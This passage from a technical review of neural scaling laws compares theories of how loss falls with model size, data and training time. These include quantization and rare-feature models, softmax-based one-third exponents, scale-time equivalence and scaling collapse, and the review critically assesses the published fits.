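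If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the exponent for model size is α. For data, suppose a network needs some minimum number of examples of a quantum, say 100, to learn it. A quantum that occurs once in a million examples then takes 100 million examples to learn. The number of quanta learned grows only as D^(1/(α+1)), so the exponent for data is α/(α+1). Michaud and colleagues get the same exponent for steps by assuming that the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often it occurs.

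The table shows how much each resource must increase to halve the reducible loss under the two theories. It assumes that the k-th item contributes a loss proportional to 1/k², which means a = 2 in one theory and α = 1 in the other.

| | Parameters | Unique data, reused | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed features, b = 1.5 | 2× | 2× | 2.8× |
| Discrete quanta | 2× | 4× | 4× |

Data acts like model size in the first theory and like training time in the second. The theories differ because they make different assumptions about what a model can learn from one example. In the feature model every example contains a little of every feature, so enough training can recover even a weak one. In the quantization model each example involves only one skill, so a model learns nothing about the others however long it trains on that example. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies this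 idea to repeated text, where further passes over the same collection cannot add examples of a rare skill that the collection lacks.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task designed to satisfy it. The task had 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. In each subtask the network had to find out which three of 100 binary digits mattered and report whether their sum was odd or even. The predicted exponents were 0.4 for model size and 0.29 for data and steps. The measured losses matched these predictions reasonably well, though the results for model size were noisier. The average loss fell smoothly even though individual subtasks went from unsolved to solved fairly abruptly, so smooth scaling can hide many sudden changes, at least on a task built this way.

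The evidence from real language models is weaker. In Pythia, a family of openly available models, the loss fell with model size with an exponent of 0.083. This excludes the largest of the seven models, which did not fit the trend. The theory implies that the frequencies of the quanta decline with an exponent of 1.083. To check this, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that relied on similar parts of the network. The sizes of the groups declined with an exponent of about 1.24, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the agreement is loose. Most tokens also became easier to predict at several model sizes, whereas learning a single quantum would have produced one jump. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on many quanta, but acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

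*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also objects that the groups found by such methods often do not correspond to skills a person could name, and that the theory treats skills as independent although some build on others.

The predicted relation between exponents is easier to check. With an exponent of 0.35 for model size, as in the corrected Chinchilla law, the quantization model predicts 0.26 for data, but the measured value is 0.37 with a standard error of 0.02. Rosenfeld and colleagues also found steeper curves for data than for model size on most of their datasets, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. It proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which the number of skills learned grows in direct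 proportion to the steps, so that time and model size have equal exponents. Neither version works if the k-th skill has a frequency proportional to 1/k, because both then predict an exponent of zero.

### What changes when the network learns its own features

The feature model assumes that the features never change. This is nearly true of some extremely wide networks, which can fit their training data with only tiny adjustments to each parameter. Theorists call this lazy training. Ordinary networks change their features as they learn, and *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* shows how much this can matter.

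The main test on real images used a network trained to tell animate from inanimate objects in CIFAR-5M, a collection of about five million small pictures. Measurements of the untrained network gave a = 1.15 and b = 2. With these values, the theory predicts that loss falls with compute C as C^(−0.05), so halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. A lazy version of the network followed this prediction closely, but ordinary networks improved much faster.

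Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the model by letting training change the strength of its features. The effect depends on β = (a−1)/b, the exponent for time in the lazy model. If β is above 1, changing the features lowers the loss but does not change the exponent. If β is below 1, the exponent for time rises from β to 2β/(1+β), which is almost double when β is very small. The exponent for model size stays at a−1 except on very easy tasks. Bordelon and colleagues consider β below 1 the usual case for real data.

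The improvement occurs because features that help with the task grow stronger during training, and gradient descent learns strong features faster. On a hard task this strengthening never stops, so the network learns weak features progressively earlier than a lazy network would. The exponent for model size does not improve because, in this model, training can strengthen or weaken the available features but cannot create any outside the original N-dimensional set.

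In the example above, a = 2 and b = 1.5 give β = 0.67, and feature learning raises the exponent for time to 0.8. Halving the loss then takes about 2.4 times as many steps, instead of 2.8 times. The best model size grows as C^0.44 and the best training time as C^0.56, which is closer to an even split than before.

For other values, the asymmetry can vanish or reverse. According to these formulas, time has the larger exponent whenever (a−1) + b is less than 2. If a−1 is 0.35, roughly the Chinchilla exponent for model size, time and model size have equal exponents at b = 1.65, while the lazy model would need b = 1 for equal exponents. Two different accounts of the data can therefore produce the same measured similarity, and only an independent measurement of b could distinguish them.

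Bordelon and colleagues tested their formula on networks that learned curves made of waves, where they could set a and b themselves, and it matched the results very well. It also worked well on a million artificial images of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-5M the loss first followed the new exponent and later fell even faster, so the extended model still omits some of what an ordinary network gains by learning features. The model also uses squared error and plain gradient descent, whereas language models use a logarithmic loss and adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size separately for each parameter.

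The choice of optimiser matters to this theory because the theory treats time differently only because weak features are learned slowly. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, compared optimisers on a model with fixed random features. With variances typical of language, the exponent for model size was 0.12 under gradient descent and 0.31 under natural gradient descent, which learns strong and weak features at more similar rates. Halving the loss would take about 320 times the parameters under gradient descent and about nine times under natural gradient descent. The optimiser should not matter this much once a model is trained to completion, so part of the difference may come from runs that had not finished training. Ramani and Jain leave open whether the effect carries over to large language models.

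*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) finds that fits are more reliable when all optimisers share one set of exponents and only the constants differ. This makes comparisons stable, but it assumes the exponents are equal, so it cannot confirm that they are. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) separates time from data more directly. Under Adam, the most common adaptive optimiser, the loss did not follow a single power law in training time, but the best loss for a given amount of data fell with an exponent of one third, the same as under plain gradient descent. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that general properties of language models fix the exponents, largely regardless of how the features in the data are distributed.

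## Two rival accounts of the exponents: rare features and the softmax function

Two theories from 2026 disagree about whether the exponents for model size and data should be equal. Sous and Winer, in *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features*, argue that the exponents differ whenever the useful features are rare enough. Liu and Gore argue that the network's design fixes both at one third, almost regardless of the data.

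### Features that a dataset may never contain

Sous and Winer change the dense feature model's assumption that every example contains a little of every feature. One of their illustrations is "pheochromocytoma", the name of a rare tumour, which appears in very few documents but is highly informative where it does. However many parameters a network has, it cannot learn what the word implies from a collection that lacks it.

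In their model, feature k is present in an example with probability

p_k = 1/k^(α₁+1)

and is otherwise exactly zero. When present, it has size 1/k^((α₂+1)/2). The constant α₁ therefore controls how quickly features become rare, and α₂ how quickly they become weak. A feature's variance is its probability times its squared size, or 1/k^(α₁+α₂+2). The learner is the same as in the model of Maloney and colleagues and trains to completion.

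If only model size is limited, rarity makes no difference to the earlier argument, and the exponent is again one less than the power at which the variances decline:

α_N = α₁ + α₂ + 1

Limited data works differently. The chance that D examples all lack feature k is (1 − p_k)^D, or about e^(−D·p_k). This is close to zero for common features and close to one for features much rarer than one in D. Adding up the chances over all features gives the expected number that occur at least once:

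K(D) = Γ(1 − 1/(α₁+1)) × D^(1/(α₁+1))

The gamma function, Γ, only contributes a constant here. Every feature that never occurs adds its whole variance to the loss, so the exponent for data is

α_D = (α₁ + α₂ + 1)/(α₁ + 1)

This is smaller than α_N whenever α₁ is above zero. If α₁ is zero or negative, the features become rarer slowly enough that D examples reveal roughly the first D of them. That is about as many as D examples could determine, so the two exponents are equal.

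Sous and Winer ran their simulations with α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0.3, so feature k occurs in one example out of k², and K(D) is about 1.77 × √D. Ten thousand examples contain about 177 different features, and a million contain about 1,770, only ten times as many for a hundred times the data. The exponents are 2.3 for model size and 1.15 for data, so ten times the parameters lowers the loss by a factor of about 200, as does a hundred times the data. In the simulations, losses from a wide range of model and data sizes fell on a single curve after rescaling by these exponents.

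The formulas also include the quantization model as a special case. With α₂ = −1, all features are equally strong when they appear, and both exponents match those that Michaud and colleagues derived for discrete skills.

The asymmetry is weaker in a network with a nonlinear layer. Sous and Winer fed the same artificial data through a fixed random layer that sets negative values to zero, and trained only the weights after it. The exponents were about 1.5 for model size and 1.2 for data size, so the ratio between them fell from 2 to 1.25. With dense data, both exponents were about 1.5. They did not test a network that learns its own features, or a language model.

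Rare features also change the best use of compute. To keep the limits from data and model size balanced, D has to grow as N^(α₁+1), which is N² in the example. Under the usual formula C = 6ND, a developer with a thousand times the compute should then use 10 times the parameters and 100 times the data. Sous and Winer assume that training takes more compute, proportional to N²D, because their learner trains to completion. This gives about 5.6 times the parameters and 32 times the data, so data still grows as the square of model size. The more steeply feature frequency falls, the further the balance shifts towards data.

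Under the theory, the ratio α_N/α_D equals 1 + α₁, so α₁ could be calculated from the exponents of language models. Sous and Winer cite Hoffmann and colleagues' unequal exponents as a reason to look for an asymmetric theory. Those exponents have a ratio of 1.19, which implies α₁ ≈ 0.19, but the corrected exponents have a ratio of 0.95, which gives no sign of the effect. This does not refute the theory, because the Chinchilla runs made only one pass over the data, and Sous and Winer warn that training for only a few passes may partly or entirely hide the influence of rare features.

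### Exponents fixed by the network's design

Liu and Gore divide the reducible loss into three parts:

L = L₀ + c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

L₀ is the irreducible loss. The width, m, is how many numbers the network uses internally to represent each token, and the depth, ℓ, is its number of layers. Training time, τ, is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, so a step at half the learning rate counts as half a step. In this theory, changing the data or the details of the architecture changes the coefficients c_τ, c_m and c_ℓ but not the exponents.

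The exponent for training time comes from the softmax, the function that turns a network's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If only two tokens are plausible, the higher-scoring one gets a probability of 73% when the scores differ by 1 and 99.3% when they differ by 5. When the right answer is nearly certain, the network therefore has to learn large differences between scores as well as the right ranking.

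Suppose the network already ranks the tokens correctly and training only multiplies all the scores by a growing factor, β. Once β is large, nearly all the remaining loss comes from examples where the top two scores are almost equal. Doubling β halves the range of gaps that still add much to the loss, so it halves the loss. Because the loss is proportional to 1/β, its slope, which drives gradient descent, is proportional to 1/β². The next doubling of β therefore has to cover twice the distance at a quarter of the speed, which takes eight times as long. Halving the loss takes eight times the training, which is an exponent of one third.

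This argument depends on sharply peaked answers and some close calls, but not on a power law in the data. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, tested it on a one-layer network that learned to copy the probabilities of another. The loss fell roughly exponentially when the target probabilities were fairly even, but followed a power law with an exponent near one third when they were sharply peaked. The power law holds only in a middle stage, after β has become large and before it gets close to its target.

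In *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026) reached the same exponent for a classifier whose training labels are always certain. At a constant learning rate, the share of wrong answers also falls with an exponent of one third, because noise from the small batches keeps disturbing the boundaries between classes. Lowering the learning rate during training gives the two measures different exponents. If the rate falls as one over the square root of the step number, the exponent in steps becomes about 0.42 for wrong answers but only 0.17 for the loss. A universal exponent in τ can therefore look quite different on a graph of loss against steps.

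It is less certain which softmax slows training. A language model has one at its output and many more in its attention layers, where they determine how much the network uses each earlier token. The original theory described the output softmax, but in the Pythia models the output scores stopped growing while the loss kept falling at the predicted rate. In *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) found that some attention scores kept growing, with an exponent close to one third.

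They then trained a small Pythia model to match another model's output scores directly, without passing them through the output softmax. The later part of the loss curve still followed the one-third law, and some attention scores kept growing. This rules out the output softmax as the only cause and makes attention the more likely bottleneck. The exponent alone cannot distinguish the two versions of the theory, since both predict the same loss curve.

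### Why model size gets the same exponent

The width term comes from superposition, in which a language model represents many more features than it has internal dimensions. The features have to share directions, so they interfere. In a space with m dimensions, the squared overlap between two random directions averages 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference and the loss it causes.

For depth, Liu and Gore draw on evidence that most layers make small, similar corrections to the same internal representation. If the errors in these corrections are independent, averaging partly cancels them, and the average squared error falls with the depth ℓ as 1/ℓ. If the layers instead traced a smooth process in ever finer steps, the loss would fall as 1/ℓ³, but measurements on language models fit averaging better.

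A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has roughly 12 × m² × ℓ parameters. The best shape for a given N keeps the ratio of width to depth constant, so a model with eight times the parameters is twice as wide and twice as deep. This halves both the width term and the depth term in the loss, which gives model size an exponent of one third. For Chinchilla's runs, the fitted coefficients give a best ratio of about 64, but even ratios from about 20 to 180 raise the reducible loss by less than 5%. Increasing width alone would eventually stop helping, because the depth term would remain.

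Training time and model size thus have equal exponents for unrelated reasons. The time exponent is one third because score growth slows as scores get larger, and the size exponent is one third because a network's parameter count is proportional to its width squared times its depth. In the dense feature model, by contrast, model size and data have equal exponents because they cut off the same list of features. Both theories predict matching curves, so such curves cannot show that the resources work through a common mechanism.

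Liu and Gore extend the time exponent to data because, in one-pass training, D is roughly proportional to τ if the learning-rate schedules have similar shapes. On this view, the data exponent results from the training process, and pretraining may be limited by the number of training steps rather than the amount of unique data. With exponents of one third for both N and D, compute is best split evenly between them, and the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6). Halving that loss requires 64 times the compute, with eight times the parameters and eight times the data.

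### How well the fixed exponents fit

Liu and Gore's position paper puts forward a hypothesis and explores its consequences before fully verifying it. Its main fits set the exponents to the predicted values and adjust only the coefficients. A good fit therefore shows that the data are compatible with the theory, but not that the predicted exponents fit better than others. The supplementary fits are a better test because they leave the exponents free.

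| Models | Resource | Predicted exponent | Freely fitted exponent (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Training time, τ | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.37 across four models |
| Chinchilla | Data | 0.33 | 0.34 (0.01) |
| Chinchilla | Width | 1 | 0.87 (0.06) |
| Chinchilla | Depth | 1 | 0.97 (0.20) |
| Farseer | Data | 0.33 | 0.349 (0.009) |
| Farseer | Model size | 0.33 | 0.30 (0.01) |

The estimated exponents for time and data are close to one third. The evidence on width and depth is weaker. Chinchilla's width exponent is about two standard errors below the prediction, and its depth exponent is too uncertain to be much of a test. For Pythia, Liu and Gore estimated three constants from only six models. Farseer's exponent for model size is about three standard errors below the prediction, so even this favourable fit suggests a small asymmetry, in the opposite direction to the one Sous and Winer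 predict.

The fits also exclude the 10 of 245 Chinchilla runs with the least data and the 80 of 404 Farseer runs with the highest loss. Liu and Gore dropped these runs because the theory applies only to well-trained models. But they chose the cut-offs that minimised the uncertainty in their own formula's coefficients, which probably favours that formula.

Their check of the compute exponent has a similar weakness. They grouped runs by compute, fitted a curve to each group and took the model size at the curve's lowest point as the best. That size grew as C^0.51 for Chinchilla and C^0.52 for Farseer, and the loss at those points closely followed the predicted C^(−1/6). However, the fitted curves already assumed exponents of one third for model size and data, so these results are not independent confirmation.

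Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who trained the Farseer models, drew a different conclusion from them. In *Predictable Scale*, they trained about 1,000 language models and measured how much the loss fell each time the data grew by a factor of √2. Subtracting one loss from the other removes the irreducible loss and any other term that depends only on model size, so the result does not rely on estimates of them. The falls in loss followed a power law in data size, but the exponent depended on model size. Their fitted formula gives an exponent of 0.31 for a model with a billion parameters and 0.21 for one with 6.4 billion.

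If that is right, data has no single exponent to compare with the one for model size. The practical advice on how much data to use also changes. Liu and Gore's fit to the Farseer runs gives a constant optimum of about 21 tokens per parameter, while Li and colleagues find that the best ratio rises steadily with compute and consider 20 a good rule only at around 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations.

Li and colleagues' formula has nine constants, so it should fit more closely than a simple sum. It also did better on runs outside the fit, including a model with 25.1 billion parameters. Its average error on those runs was 0.50%, against 2.68% for the Chinchilla law with free exponents. Liu and Gore could reply that their exponents apply to τ, and that developers change the learning rate and batch size between runs, which changes how τ relates to data. Their theory of training time could then still hold, but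 the exponent for data would depend on the developer's settings.

An even split of compute between model size and data cannot determine the exponents. If the loss is a sum of power laws and compute is 6ND, the best model size grows as C raised to α_D/(α_N + α_D). Equal exponents give C^0.50, whatever their value. Farseer's freely fitted exponents, 0.30 and 0.349, give C^0.54. With 100 times the compute, the best model would therefore be 12 times as large instead of 10 times. This difference is hard to detect because the loss changes little near the optimum. Sous and Winer make the same point about the evidence for symmetry in general.

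### Measurements that would separate the accounts

Both mechanisms could operate in the same network. Kühn and colleagues combined them in a model with many separate subtasks, where the k-th most common subtask has a frequency proportional to 1/k^ν. With unlimited capacity, the overall error falls with an exponent equal to the smaller of 1/3 and 1 − 1/ν, which are equal at ν = 1.5. If ν = 1.2, the exponent is 0.17, because most of the remaining error comes from rare subtasks on which the network has had little training. If ν = 2, rare subtasks would allow an exponent of 0.5, but the slow growth of the scores limits it to 1/3.

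If a network can represent only the most common subtasks, its error approaches a floor set by the missing ones, and the error above that floor falls with an exponent of one third even if rare subtasks are plentiful. Kühn and colleagues suggest that this may describe the Pythia models, which were trained for a long time at fixed sizes. Pythia's one-third curves are therefore compatible with data that contain many rare features. Liu and Gore propose another way to reconcile the two accounts, in which the statistics of the data govern the early part of training and the softmax governs the later part.

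Measuring the error separately for common and rare patterns would be more informative than another average loss curve. In Kühn and colleagues' model, every subtask eventually improves with an exponent of one third, but rare ones start later. In Sous and Winer's theory, the remaining error of a very large, fully trained network comes almost entirely from features absent from its training set. Researchers could check this by planting artificial facts in the training text at known frequencies and testing the network on facts it saw often, once or never.

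They could also vary how quickly the planted facts become rare while keeping the network and the training schedule the same. Sous and Winer predict that the ratio of the two exponents should change with α₁, while Liu and Gore predict that only the coefficients should change. To test both theories fairly, the experiment would need one-pass runs, which Liu and Gore's data exponent describes, and runs that reuse a fixed dataset until the loss stops falling, which Sous and Winer's data exponent describes.

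## Trading model size against training time

Boopathy and Fiete argue that only the product of model size and training time matters, so a larger network is in effect a smaller one trained for longer. They call this scale-time equivalence and support it with a theorem about the speed of learning and tests on small image classifiers.

### Why extra parameters speed up learning

Suppose a model's output is the sum of its weights, all starting at zero, and the correct output is 1. At each step, gradient descent raises every weight by the learning rate times the gap between the output and 1. With 10 weights and a learning rate of 0.001, each step closes 1% of the remaining gap, and 37% of the original gap is left after 100 steps. With 20 weights, each step closes 2%, and 36% is left after 50 steps. Doubling the number of weights about halves the number of steps needed because every weight moves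 the output in the same direction.

The theorem extends this to a much wider class of models. It starts from a very large network whose behaviour depends on only r combinations of its parameters, written α. A smaller network can adjust just p numbers, each of which shifts all the large network's parameters in its own random direction. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, α changes at the rate

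dα/dt = −η K R Rᵀ Kᵀ ∇L(α)

Here η is the learning rate, ∇L is the slope of the loss, K is the fixed matrix that turns parameters into α, and R is the matrix of random directions. R Rᵀ is a sum of p independent random terms, and its average is p times the identity matrix. Replacing it with that average gives dα/dt ≈ −pη K Kᵀ ∇L(α), so p only multiplies the speed at which α changes. Networks with different numbers of adjustable numbers p have therefore learned about the same function when their training times t give the same product p × t.

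The approximation has an error, and the theorem limits it. With probability at least 1 − ε, the distance between the network's α and the value that depends only on p × t is at most

c/√(pε) × (e^(k·p·t) − 1)

where c and k do not depend on p or t. At the same p × t, four times the parameters halve this limit. But the limit rises exponentially with training progress, because small early differences can grow. Once k·p·t reaches 5, for example, doubling it raises the limit about 150-fold. The actual error may be far smaller, but the guarantee is weakest for small networks late in training, where a substitute for a large network would be most useful.

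The theorem also assumes that the learning rate stays fixed as the network grows. In the example above, 10 weights with a learning rate of 0.002 would have learned as fast as 20 weights with 0.001, with no extra computation. So some of the apparent benefit of size comes from a higher effective learning rate, which larger networks often cannot use. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger language models needed lower learning rates to keep training stable. Their rule of thumb gives a model with a billion parameters about a quarter of the learning rate of one with a million.

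### Tests on small image networks

Boopathy and Fiete first checked the theorem on a linear model with three quantities to learn and up to 1,000 adjustable parameters. The number of steps needed to reach a given loss fell in proportion to the number of parameters, as predicted.

Boopathy and Fiete then trained two kinds of neural network with plain stochastic gradient descent: a seven-layer convolutional network (designed for images) and a six-layer fully connected one. The networks learned to recognise handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and house numbers (SVHN). The widest networks were 100 times as wide as the narrowest, the training sets ranged from 100 to 50,000 images, and each run lasted up to 100 epochs. For each width, they recorded how many epochs the network needed before it generalised at all. Wider networks needed fewer epochs, and the trade-off was close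 to proportional for both designs on all three datasets.

However, a network counted as generalising once its mean squared error on test images fell below 0.09, which is a low bar. With the usual targets of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other nine, a network that gave every class a score of 0.1 regardless of the image would have an error of exactly 0.09. The test therefore measures how soon a network starts to do better than guessing, not whether a narrow network eventually becomes as good as a wide one.

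The tests measure size by the cube root of the parameter count, which is another weak point. Boopathy and Fiete wanted an effective size, meaning the largest number of training examples a network can fit, and they used a heuristic argument to arrive at the cube root. A network of width m has about m² parameters. If it behaves like an average of m² tiny models whose errors partly cancel, its squared error on n training examples should be proportional to n²/m². A comparison with linear models suggests n²/p³ for a network of effective size p, and the two expressions agree if p³ = m². Under this measure, halving the training time requires eight times as many parameters, whereas applying the theorem to the raw count would require only twice as many. The proportional trade-off in the tests therefore depends on a choice of size measure that does not follow from the theorem.

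The equivalence produced useful predictions. Boopathy and Fiete estimated the error of a large network after a few epochs by looking up the error of a small one at the same product of effective size and time. For example, a network with 1,000 parameters has an effective size of 10 and one with a million has an effective size of 100, so the small network's error after 100 epochs would be the estimate for the large network's error after 10. On MNIST, these predictions were near the true errors and closely matched the size at which networks began to generalise. Predictions in the other direction, from networks of many sizes trained for one epoch, also worked fairly well. Boopathy and Fiete think that tuning the trade-off for each dataset and network design would correct the small remaining discrepancies.

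With the Adam optimiser, the trade-off did not hold consistently. As networks grew, the number of epochs needed to generalise first fell and then rose. Boopathy and Fiete suggest that this is because Adam takes smaller effective steps in very large networks. The trade-off may therefore not extend to language models, which they did not test and which developers usually train with Adam or a similar optimiser.

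### Where the exchange rate becomes infinite

The theorem assumes that p is larger than r, so even the smaller network has enough parameters to represent whatever the large one can learn, though it may learn more slowly. In the Chinchilla formula, by contrast, no amount of training reduces the model-size term.

Under the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, a model with a billion parameters would have a loss of 2.26 nats after a trillion tokens of fresh text, 2.21 after ten trillion and 2.19 after a hundred trillion. Its loss could never get below 2.17, however much text it trained on. A model with seven billion parameters would reach 2.17 after about 138 billion tokens.

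Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, derived the exchange rate for the general case. They assumed that the exponents for model size and data have the same value, a. If a model has a fraction k of the most efficient size for a given loss, it needs

(2 − k^(−a))^(−1/a)

times as many tokens to reach that loss. The next table uses a = 0.35, close to the corrected Chinchilla exponents, and compares the result with a rule in which only the product of size and time matters.

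| Model size, relative to the most efficient | Tokens if only the product mattered | Tokens under the fitted law | Compute under the fitted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 2.5× | 1.25× |
| 25% | 4× | 16× | 4.1× |
| 20% | 5× | 57× | 11× |
| 15% | 6.7× | 3,500× | 530× |
| Below 13.8% | More than 7.2× | No amount is enough | – |

At the most efficient size, the model-size term and the data term each make up half of the reducible loss. Shrinking the model to 13.8% of that size doubles the model-size term, which then equals the entire original reducible loss, so no finite amount of training data could match that loss. Even an infinitely large model would need 13.8% of the original tokens to match it.

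The law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to model size and training steps also limits the trade, though at a different point. A model 2.2 times the most efficient size needs 45% fewer steps to reach the same loss, whereas a strict product rule would give 55% fewer. The formula also implies that a model below about 29% of the most efficient size can never reach that loss, however long it trains.

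The near-proportional exchange in the first row of the table is not evidence for scale-time equivalence either. At the most efficient size, a model 1% smaller needs about 1% more tokens to reach the same loss. If it needed fewer, the smaller model would save compute, and the original size would not be the most efficient. Any smooth law with a best model size therefore approximates a product rule near that size. A strict product rule would have no best size, because at a fixed batch size compute is proportional to the same product. If the rule used the cube root of the parameter count instead, the smallest model would always need the least compute. Hoffmann and colleagues instead found a best size at each level of compute, with higher losses for smaller and larger models.

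The exact limit is an extrapolation, since no one can train a model forever, but there is more direct evidence that small language models stop improving. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) studied models whose performance drops late in training and then levels off, and traced the problem to the last layer. When a model represents each token with fewer than about 1,000 numbers, this layer cannot express all the patterns in real text, and the internal representations tend to degenerate late in training. Further training can therefore make these models worse, which neither the theorem nor the fitted laws predict.

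### Why developers make the trade anyway

Small models are cheaper to run, so developers often train them far beyond the point that makes the best use of training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of LLaMA-3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that Meta trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, rather than the usual 20. By the formula above, it should match a model of about 34 billion parameters trained at 20 tokens per parameter, but with about five times the training compute. The smaller model would need less than a quarter of the computation to produce each token, so after about 11 trillion tokens of use, its total compute for training and use would be lower. These figures assume that the formula still holds at such an extreme ratio.

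Bergsma and colleagues chose a more moderate ratio, 234 tokens per parameter, for the most heavily trained models in their Celerity family. They estimated that this ratio would reduce model size by 62% but require 67% more compute. Doubling the compute again would have reduced the size by only about another 11%.

The case for small models is stronger when the compute they save on each answer is used for more attempts. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted scaling laws to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, giving each model the same compute budget for answering a question. A budget that allows one attempt by a model with 70 billion parameters allows ten by a model with 7 billion. Under this constraint, the best model was much smaller and trained on much more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, and newly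 trained models confirmed the advantage. But a question counted as solved if any attempt was correct, so extra attempts made up for weaker individual answers. The result therefore does not show that longer training made the small model as good as a large one.

### Faster learning in larger language models

Larger language models reach a given loss in fewer steps. When Kaplan and colleagues fixed a target loss, a very large model needed almost 100 times less text than the smallest model that could reach it. *Train Large, Then Compress* (2020) reports the same pattern for both wider and deeper transformers. Its larger models also reached a given loss in fewer hours, although each step took longer.

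Scale-time equivalence predicts this, but so does the Chinchilla formula. In that formula, a larger model reaches the target sooner only because its size term is smaller, so it can stop training while its data term is still high. The two explanations differ in how much training a larger model saves. Under a product rule, seven times the parameters would always cut the training needed by a factor of seven. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the Chinchilla formula predicts that a model with seven billion parameters needs 2.6 times less text than one with a billion to reach a loss of 2.6 nats, and 27 times less to reach 2.25. This factor grows without limit as the target approaches the lowest loss the smaller model can reach.

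How much a larger model speeds up memorisation also depends on the target. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) measured how many passes over a text language models needed before they could reproduce a given share of it. Larger models needed fewer passes to reach 90%, but size made little difference for small shares. Among models that fill in missing words, the larger ones memorised more slowly at first and overtook the smaller ones later.

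In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) came closer to separating learning speed from capacity. They used μP, which adjusts the starting weights and learning rates so that features change at a similar rate at every width. In one-pass training, wide and narrow networks had almost identical loss curves at first, and gave nearly the same predictions on individual test examples. On harder tasks, such as language modelling, the narrower networks later fell behind.

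In this set-up, wider networks did not learn faster at first, so the early speed-up in the theorem depends on how the developer sets up the network. Boopathy and Fiete acknowledge that other set-ups may have a different form of equivalence. The later gap looks more like a limit on capacity. Vyas and colleagues also averaged the outputs of many narrow networks, which removes the random differences between them, but a single wide network still did better.

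### Loss curves that coincide after rescaling

Large and small models are most precisely alike in the shape of their loss curves. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 10 million to 80 million parameters to predict chess moves and the contents of small images. They trained each model for the most efficient time for its size. They then measured time as a fraction of the full run, subtracted the estimated irreducible loss from the loss, and divided the remainder by its final value.

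After this rescaling, the curves of all sizes nearly coincided, which is called scaling collapse. When the learning rate fell to zero during training, the curves of different sizes differed less than repeated runs of a single model did, for up to half of training. This is possible because dividing each curve by its own final loss cancels much of the random variation within a run.

A simple law explains most of the effect. Suppose the reducible loss is 1/t^(1/3) + 1/N^(1/3), where t is training time and N is model size, each in suitable units. The most efficient training time is then proportional to N, and the two terms are equal at the end of every run. If x is the fraction of the run completed, the rescaled loss is

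(x^(−1/3) + 1)/2

This expression no longer contains model size, so every model has 1.5 times its final reducible loss after an eighth of its run. But the 1 in the brackets is the size term, which longer training doesn't reduce. If training continued to eight times the planned length, the rescaled loss would fall to 0.75, and it could never fall below 0.5. A model eight times as large, trained for eight times as long, would finish with exactly 0.5 times the smaller model's final reducible loss. The two models' curves have the same shape, but no amount of further training would bring the smaller model down to the larger model's final loss.

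Collapse is therefore strong evidence that the loss curves share a shape, but it is no evidence that model size and training time can be exchanged. It requires size and time to grow together in the right proportion, and it broke down when Qiu and colleagues increased training time too quickly with model size. For size and time to be exchangeable, the original losses would have to coincide without rescaling. If only the product of size and time mattered, the curves of all models would fall on a single line when plotted against compute. Instead, a different size has the lowest loss at each level of compute, and Qiu and colleagues used this to work out the best training times.

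Later work has found collapse in larger and more varied models. *Abra* (2026) reports it in six image generators, whose rescaled curves differed by no more than random variation after the first 15% of training. Bergsma and colleagues found it in language models with up to 3.9 billion parameters, provided the models had the same number of tokens per parameter, the same pattern of learning rates and a similar optimiser timescale. This timescale is roughly the share of the run over which the optimiser averages its updates. The curves of Meta's Llama 2 family, which did not meet these conditions, did not coincide.

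Bergsma and colleagues also found that the ratio of tokens to parameters affects the shape of the loss curve far more than the product of the two does. At 20 tokens per parameter, models with 111 million and 3.3 billion parameters had curves of nearly the same shape, although the larger model used about 1,000 times as much compute. When they kept the model size fixed and raised the number of tokens per parameter, the loss fell earlier in the run and then stayed flat for longer.

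## Training longer on the same data

The rates at which model size and training time can be traded off assume that a longer run always has new examples to learn from. Repeating old examples makes it possible to separate the effect of more training steps from the effect of more unique data.

Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, compared training on reused examples with training on fresh ones. They trained each image classifier twice with the same settings and number of steps, once with 100 passes over 50,000 images and once with a single pass over five million. No real dataset of this kind was large enough, so they built CIFAR-5M with an image generator. They scored both versions by soft error, the average probability that a classifier assigns to wrong answers.

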